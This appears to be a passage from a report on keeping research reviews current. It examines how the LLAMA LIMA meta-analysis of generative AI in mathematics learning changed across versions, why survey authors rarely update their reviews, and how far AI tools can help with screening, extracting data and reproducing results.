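
Each version of the review has a label, so two people who quote different numbers can work out why they differ. A change log lists what the team added, removed and recalculated, and why. The team should also decide how the review will end, because an abandoned review can look just like a current one. Strohmaier and colleagues intend to retire LLAMA LIMA and publish a permanent version, but they have not set a date.

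### A meta-analysis revised every two months

Strohmaier and colleagues search every two months and publish a new version in the month after each search. They include experiments that compare the mathematics performance of learners who used generative AI with that of a control group that did not. For Version 4, they searched on 1 June 2026 and found 278 new records. They read 19 of these in full and included five.

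The estimates below are in Hedges' *g*, like those in the retracted ChatGPT meta-analysis.

| Version | Date | Studies | Average effect |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | January 2026 | 15 | 0.31 |
| 4 | July 2026 | 27 | 0.49 |
| 5 | September 2026 | 34 | 0.57 |
| 6 | November 2026 | 37 | 0.52 |

The number of participants rose from 3,571 in Version 1 to 6,061 in Version 6. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true average with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, went from 0.06–0.58 to 0.32–0.72.

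The short cycle removes most of the review's own delay. If the databases list a new study promptly, it should appear in LLAMA LIMA within about one to four months, depending on when the next search takes place. In the earlier example of a review that searched in June 2025, 335 days passed between a study's appearance and the review's. If that gap were 75 days, the journal article's model would have been about 19 months old when the review appeared, instead of almost 28.

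Updating a review cannot make its primary studies any newer, though. Version 6 lists the year of the technology used in each study. Of the 37 studies, 28 used technology from 2024 or earlier, and only one used technology from 2026.

### New studies and changes of method

Between January and November, the estimate rose from 0.31 to 0.52. Strohmaier and colleagues say it remains unclear whether this means AI had become better at helping people learn mathematics, because they found no conclusive link between the effect and how recent the technology was. Comparing the study lists in Versions 1 and 6 shows that the estimate also changed for reasons unrelated to new research.

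Two of the original 15 studies are missing from Version 6, probably the two that the team removed in Version 4 after deciding that the interventions had not used generative AI. The effects listed for three of the other 13 studies have changed, one of them from 0.59 to 0.09. The team also revised several participant counts, which reduced the total for these 13 studies from 3,217 to 2,571.

Six of the 24 studies added since Version 1 had appeared before the newest study in that version. The team may have found them through broader searches or needed more data before it could use them. Version 1 had left out 12 studies only because they did not report means and standard deviations for every group.

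A simple average of the studies' effects gives a rough idea of how much each change mattered:

| Step | Studies | Simple average |
|---|---:|---:|
| Version 1 | 15 | 0.40 |
| Remove the two missing studies | 13 | 0.48 |
| Use Version 6's figures for the others | 13 | 0.43 |
| Add the six older studies | 19 | 0.36 |
| Add the 18 newer studies | 37 | 0.56 |

These averages differ from the published estimates because they weight every study equally, but they suggest that the corrections and older studies together slightly lowered the estimate, and that the newer studies more than account for the rise. The 18 newer studies have an average effect of 0.78, compared with 0.36 for the other 19.

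Better technology is one possible reason. Another is that seven of the newer studies took place in primary education, compared with four of the older ones (a fifth older study covered both primary and secondary). Version 6 reports moderate evidence that effects differ by level of education, with larger effects at primary level. Small studies may also have raised the average. The three largest studies include half of all participants, and their effects are only 0.15, 0.03 and 0.34.

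The fall from 0.57 to 0.52 between Versions 5 and 6 is harder to explain, because the team added five studies and removed two at the same time. Three studies in Version 6 came out between 13 August and 2 September 2026, probably too late for Version 5's search. Their average effect is 0.18, so the additions may well explain part of the fall. The team could have shown how much by publishing one estimate after the additions and another after the removals.

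The team explains both removals. It dropped one study after someone pointed out that the study used data from another group's paper without acknowledging it, and after writing to both papers' authors. Version 6 gives two slightly different reasons for dropping the other. In one place, the team says it had tightened its criteria for control groups, which is a change of method rather than the correction of a mistake, and in another that it had miscoded the study's control group. Still, readers learn far more from this log than from the retraction notice for the ChatGPT meta-analysis.

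### False alarms and weak evidence

Testing the same question over and over makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose an AI tool has no effect, and a team tests for one at the usual 5% level each time new data arrive. With five tests after equal amounts of new data, the chance that at least one is statistically significant is about 14%. (It would be 23%, or 1 − 0.95⁵, if the tests used entirely separate data, but each test here reuses the earlier data.)

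The team could keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% by using a stricter threshold of about 1.6% for each test. This works only if the team decides in advance to run five tests, and a living review with no end date has no fixed number of tests.

For this reason, Strohmaier and colleagues use Bayesian statistics. They begin with a prior, a range of effects they consider plausible before seeing the data, and each update shows how the evidence so far changes that range. Bayesian statistics can also distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence that there is no effect, which an ordinary significance test doesn't do. In Version 1, the estimate stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 when they tried other reasonable priors.

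Readers who treat the first interval above zero as a discovery can be misled even when a review uses Bayesian methods. LLAMA LIMA's interval was already above zero in Version 1, with 15 studies, but the team warned that the evidence did not yet allow robust conclusions. A living review can reduce this risk by stating in advance how much evidence it requires. In Version 1, the team postponed comparisons between types of intervention until there were at least ten studies in one category and ten in the others.

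Changing what a review measures creates more chances of a false positive. Version 6 examined 13 factors that might explain why effects varied, four of them new. It also replaced the time span of an intervention with the total time students spent in sessions, and found strong evidence that this total was linked to the effect. The new measure may be better, but readers would have more reason to trust the result if the team had announced the change before seeing the data or had reported both measures.

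Readers need to know which version of a review they are citing because its conclusions can change, as they did here on publication bias. Version 4's abstract says the analyses indicated "no publication bias". Version 6 calls the evidence against bias "anecdotal", because the data were only about 2.8 times as likely without bias as with it. If bias and no bias had seemed equally likely beforehand, there would still be a 27% chance that bias was present. Adjusting for possible bias barely changes the estimate, from 0.52 to 0.50, but widens the interval to 0.00–0.72.

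Anyone who quotes an old version may repeat a conclusion that the team has since softened. Someone could also choose between 0.31 and 0.57, whichever suits their argument, and cite a real version of the review for it. Strohmaier and colleagues ask authors to put the version label after the title and to use the same DOI for every version. The label matters because the shared DOI doesn't show which version an author used.

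### Why survey authors rarely update

In *Toward Living Narrative Reviews*, Fok, Siu and Weld (2025) cite an analysis of living systematic reviews about COVID-19, which found that most were never updated. Some updates may have become unnecessary as the pandemic eased, but readers could reasonably expect reviews labelled "living" to be current.

Fok and colleagues interviewed 11 people who had written survey articles on computing. They had contacted authors from 128 surveys published one to three years earlier. All 11 surveys had been peer reviewed, and most were narrative reviews. The interviews were largely about updates the authors would like to make, so they are better evidence about the obstacles to updating than about how it works in practice.

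The authors described three kinds of update. An empirical update adds new results and recalculates the numbers, and a structural update changes the survey's categories for papers. In an interpretative update, the survey's authors reconsider their conclusions, including whether researchers have since solved the problems the survey identified.

Adding a single paper's results can affect much of a survey, though it sounds like the easiest kind of update. It may mean recalculating totals, redrawing charts, rewriting the text around them and changing a conclusion. One interviewee would save up new papers and add them in batches, to avoid repeating this work for each one.

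Most of the authors expected their categories to last for several years. Yet five said they would change their surveys to account for language models, and some would reorganise the whole survey into periods before and after these models arrived. A survey of agents would probably need restructuring more often, because the set of systems called "agents" keeps changing.

Duplicates also take up a lot of time. The same work may appear as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, and one author found sorting them out "very annoying". Another removed papers that he suspected described the same prototype, which he called "more like art than an algorithm". Anyone who took over his survey could repeat those decisions only if he had written them down. Agent research has the same problem when a system changes its name between versions, as when Pro2Guard became ProbGuard.

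The main obstacle to updating a review was that authors would get little credit for it. They thought updates would help other researchers, but felt that universities and colleagues mostly reward the original publication. By the time a survey needs an update, its team may also have split up. Peer review did prompt some updates. Two authors recalled reviewers asking for a new search because a year had passed since submission, but that pressure ends when a journal accepts the paper.

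### Other ways to stay current

Governments can keep a review going by paying for it or requiring it. Fok and colleagues cite the US national climate assessment, which federal law requires every four years and whose latest edition had more than 500 authors. This approach avoids the problem of academic credit, but four years is far too long to wait for a review of AI agents.

The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, combines full editions with shorter updates. The first edition came out in January 2025. Two "key updates" followed in October and November, one on what AI systems can do and what this means for risk, the other on technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition appeared in February 2026. Publishing short updates takes less work than revising the whole report every few months, and the group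 can concentrate on what has changed most. However, readers have to combine each update with the older edition, and they can't assume that a finding still holds just because the update didn't mention it.

Lin and colleagues would like communities of researchers to maintain surveys together. Someone would set up an online page for a topic, with its scope, main questions and key references. A language model would then monitor preprint servers, conferences and leaderboards, and add summaries of new results within hours after they appear. Experts would correct the summaries, compare methods and reorganise the categories.

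The page would record who changed what and when, as version control does for software. Contributors could try a different set of categories in a separate copy, and the community would vote on whether to adopt it. An archived snapshot every three or six months would give authors a fixed version to cite. Contributors could become co-authors of a snapshot, which would partly address the complaint about credit.

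Lin and colleagues call this proposal experimental, and its speed could introduce errors. A model that relied on leaderboards might add the 95.5% score for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard without recording that people had corrected the grading by hand. One that relied on abstracts would have copied the wrong percentage from Hu and colleagues' paper on debate. Voting might settle how to arrange a page, but it can't establish whether a benchmark accepts wrong answers. New entries could carry a label such as "unchecked" until someone has read the paper, and snapshots could leave out entries with that label.

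None of the agent reviews discussed earlier is a living review. Dantas and colleagues came closest, with a later, looser search, but their experience also shows that searches can be hard to repeat. When they reran their original search strings after four months, they got only about half as many records. A team planning regular updates should save the full results of every search so that it can tell new papers from changes in the databases.

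A living review of agents modelled on LLAMA LIMA would also be subject to arXiv's rule that computer science reviews must pass peer review before they are posted. LLAMA LIMA itself appears on arXiv without formal peer review. Waiting for a journal to review each version would lose most of the time saved by updating every two months. The team could instead publish on its own website or in a university repository, as long as it kept every version available.

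For some claims, it would be better to rerun the experiment than to update the review. Reviewers who want to know whether a weakness persists in new models can repeat the original test, as Queen and Zou did for 50 findings, instead of waiting for someone to publish a study. This works best for tests with public tasks and automatic grading. Experiments with people are harder to rerun, as METR found when it tried to repeat its developer trial.

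### How much of the work AI can do

The authors Fok and colleagues interviewed were willing to let AI count papers, recalculate totals, suggest search terms and make a first pass through the results. Most doubted that it could find the important trends in a field or write an insightful survey. These opinions were published in April 2025 and concern models that companies have since replaced, so they need checking against measurements.

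One interviewee pointed out that people can easily spot an irrelevant paper that AI has let through, but are much less likely to notice a relevant one that it has left out. Suppose a model had screened the 278 records from LLAMA LIMA's search for Version 4, with a 95% chance of keeping each of the five eligible studies. It would keep all five 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so about one such update in four would lose at least one study. The loss could be permanent, because the next search would look mainly for newer records. Searching the whole period again once a year would give the team another chance to find any missed studies.

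In this case the model would save little work, since one person could read 278 titles and abstracts in a day or two. It would save more on a broad review of agents with thousands of records, but someone would then have to check a large sample of the records it excluded. The sample that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues checked was too small to rule out that many papers were missed.

Extracting data takes more judgement than screening. LLAMA LIMA changed the effects it recorded for three of its original studies, so its first figures would have been an unreliable standard for judging a model's accuracy. A model and a person could each extract the data separately, and a second person could settle any differences. This would not catch a mistake that both made, such as taking a figure from an abstract that disagrees with the paper.

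Citation-checking software is useful if a person reviews its flags, because most of those in Sakai and colleagues' audit, and all of those in İlter's first audit, were false alarms. Someone also has to check whether the cited works that exist support the claims.

AI agents can also rerun the code behind published papers, but their success varies greatly between sets of papers. In RECLAIM, a test from September 2026, the strongest agent reproduced 41% of papers with available code, data and model weights. The coding agent tested by Alizadeh and colleagues fully reproduced 78% of a set of social science papers.

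The agent in RECLAIM may have failed on papers that a person could have reproduced, so its 59% failure rate doesn't mean that 59% of the papers were wrong. Suppose an expert could reproduce 80 out of every 100 such papers, and the agent reproduced 41 of those 80 and none of the others. Then 39 of its 59 failures would be due to the agent and only 20 to the papers. A living review could accept a successful rerun as evidence that the code produces the published numbers, though not that the experiment was well designed, and have a person look into each failure.

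AI is least dependable at judging research. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. Weighing evidence in a review is a different task, but it also depends on recognising which work is sound and worth attention.

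An early 2025 study cited by Lin and colleagues found that surveys written by AI often had disordered outlines, left out influential papers and cited obscure ones too much. Newer models may do better. A team could test this by giving a model the studies from an earlier version of its own review and comparing the model's conclusions with the published ones. The published review should not be in the model's training data, so the most recent version of the review would make the fairest test.
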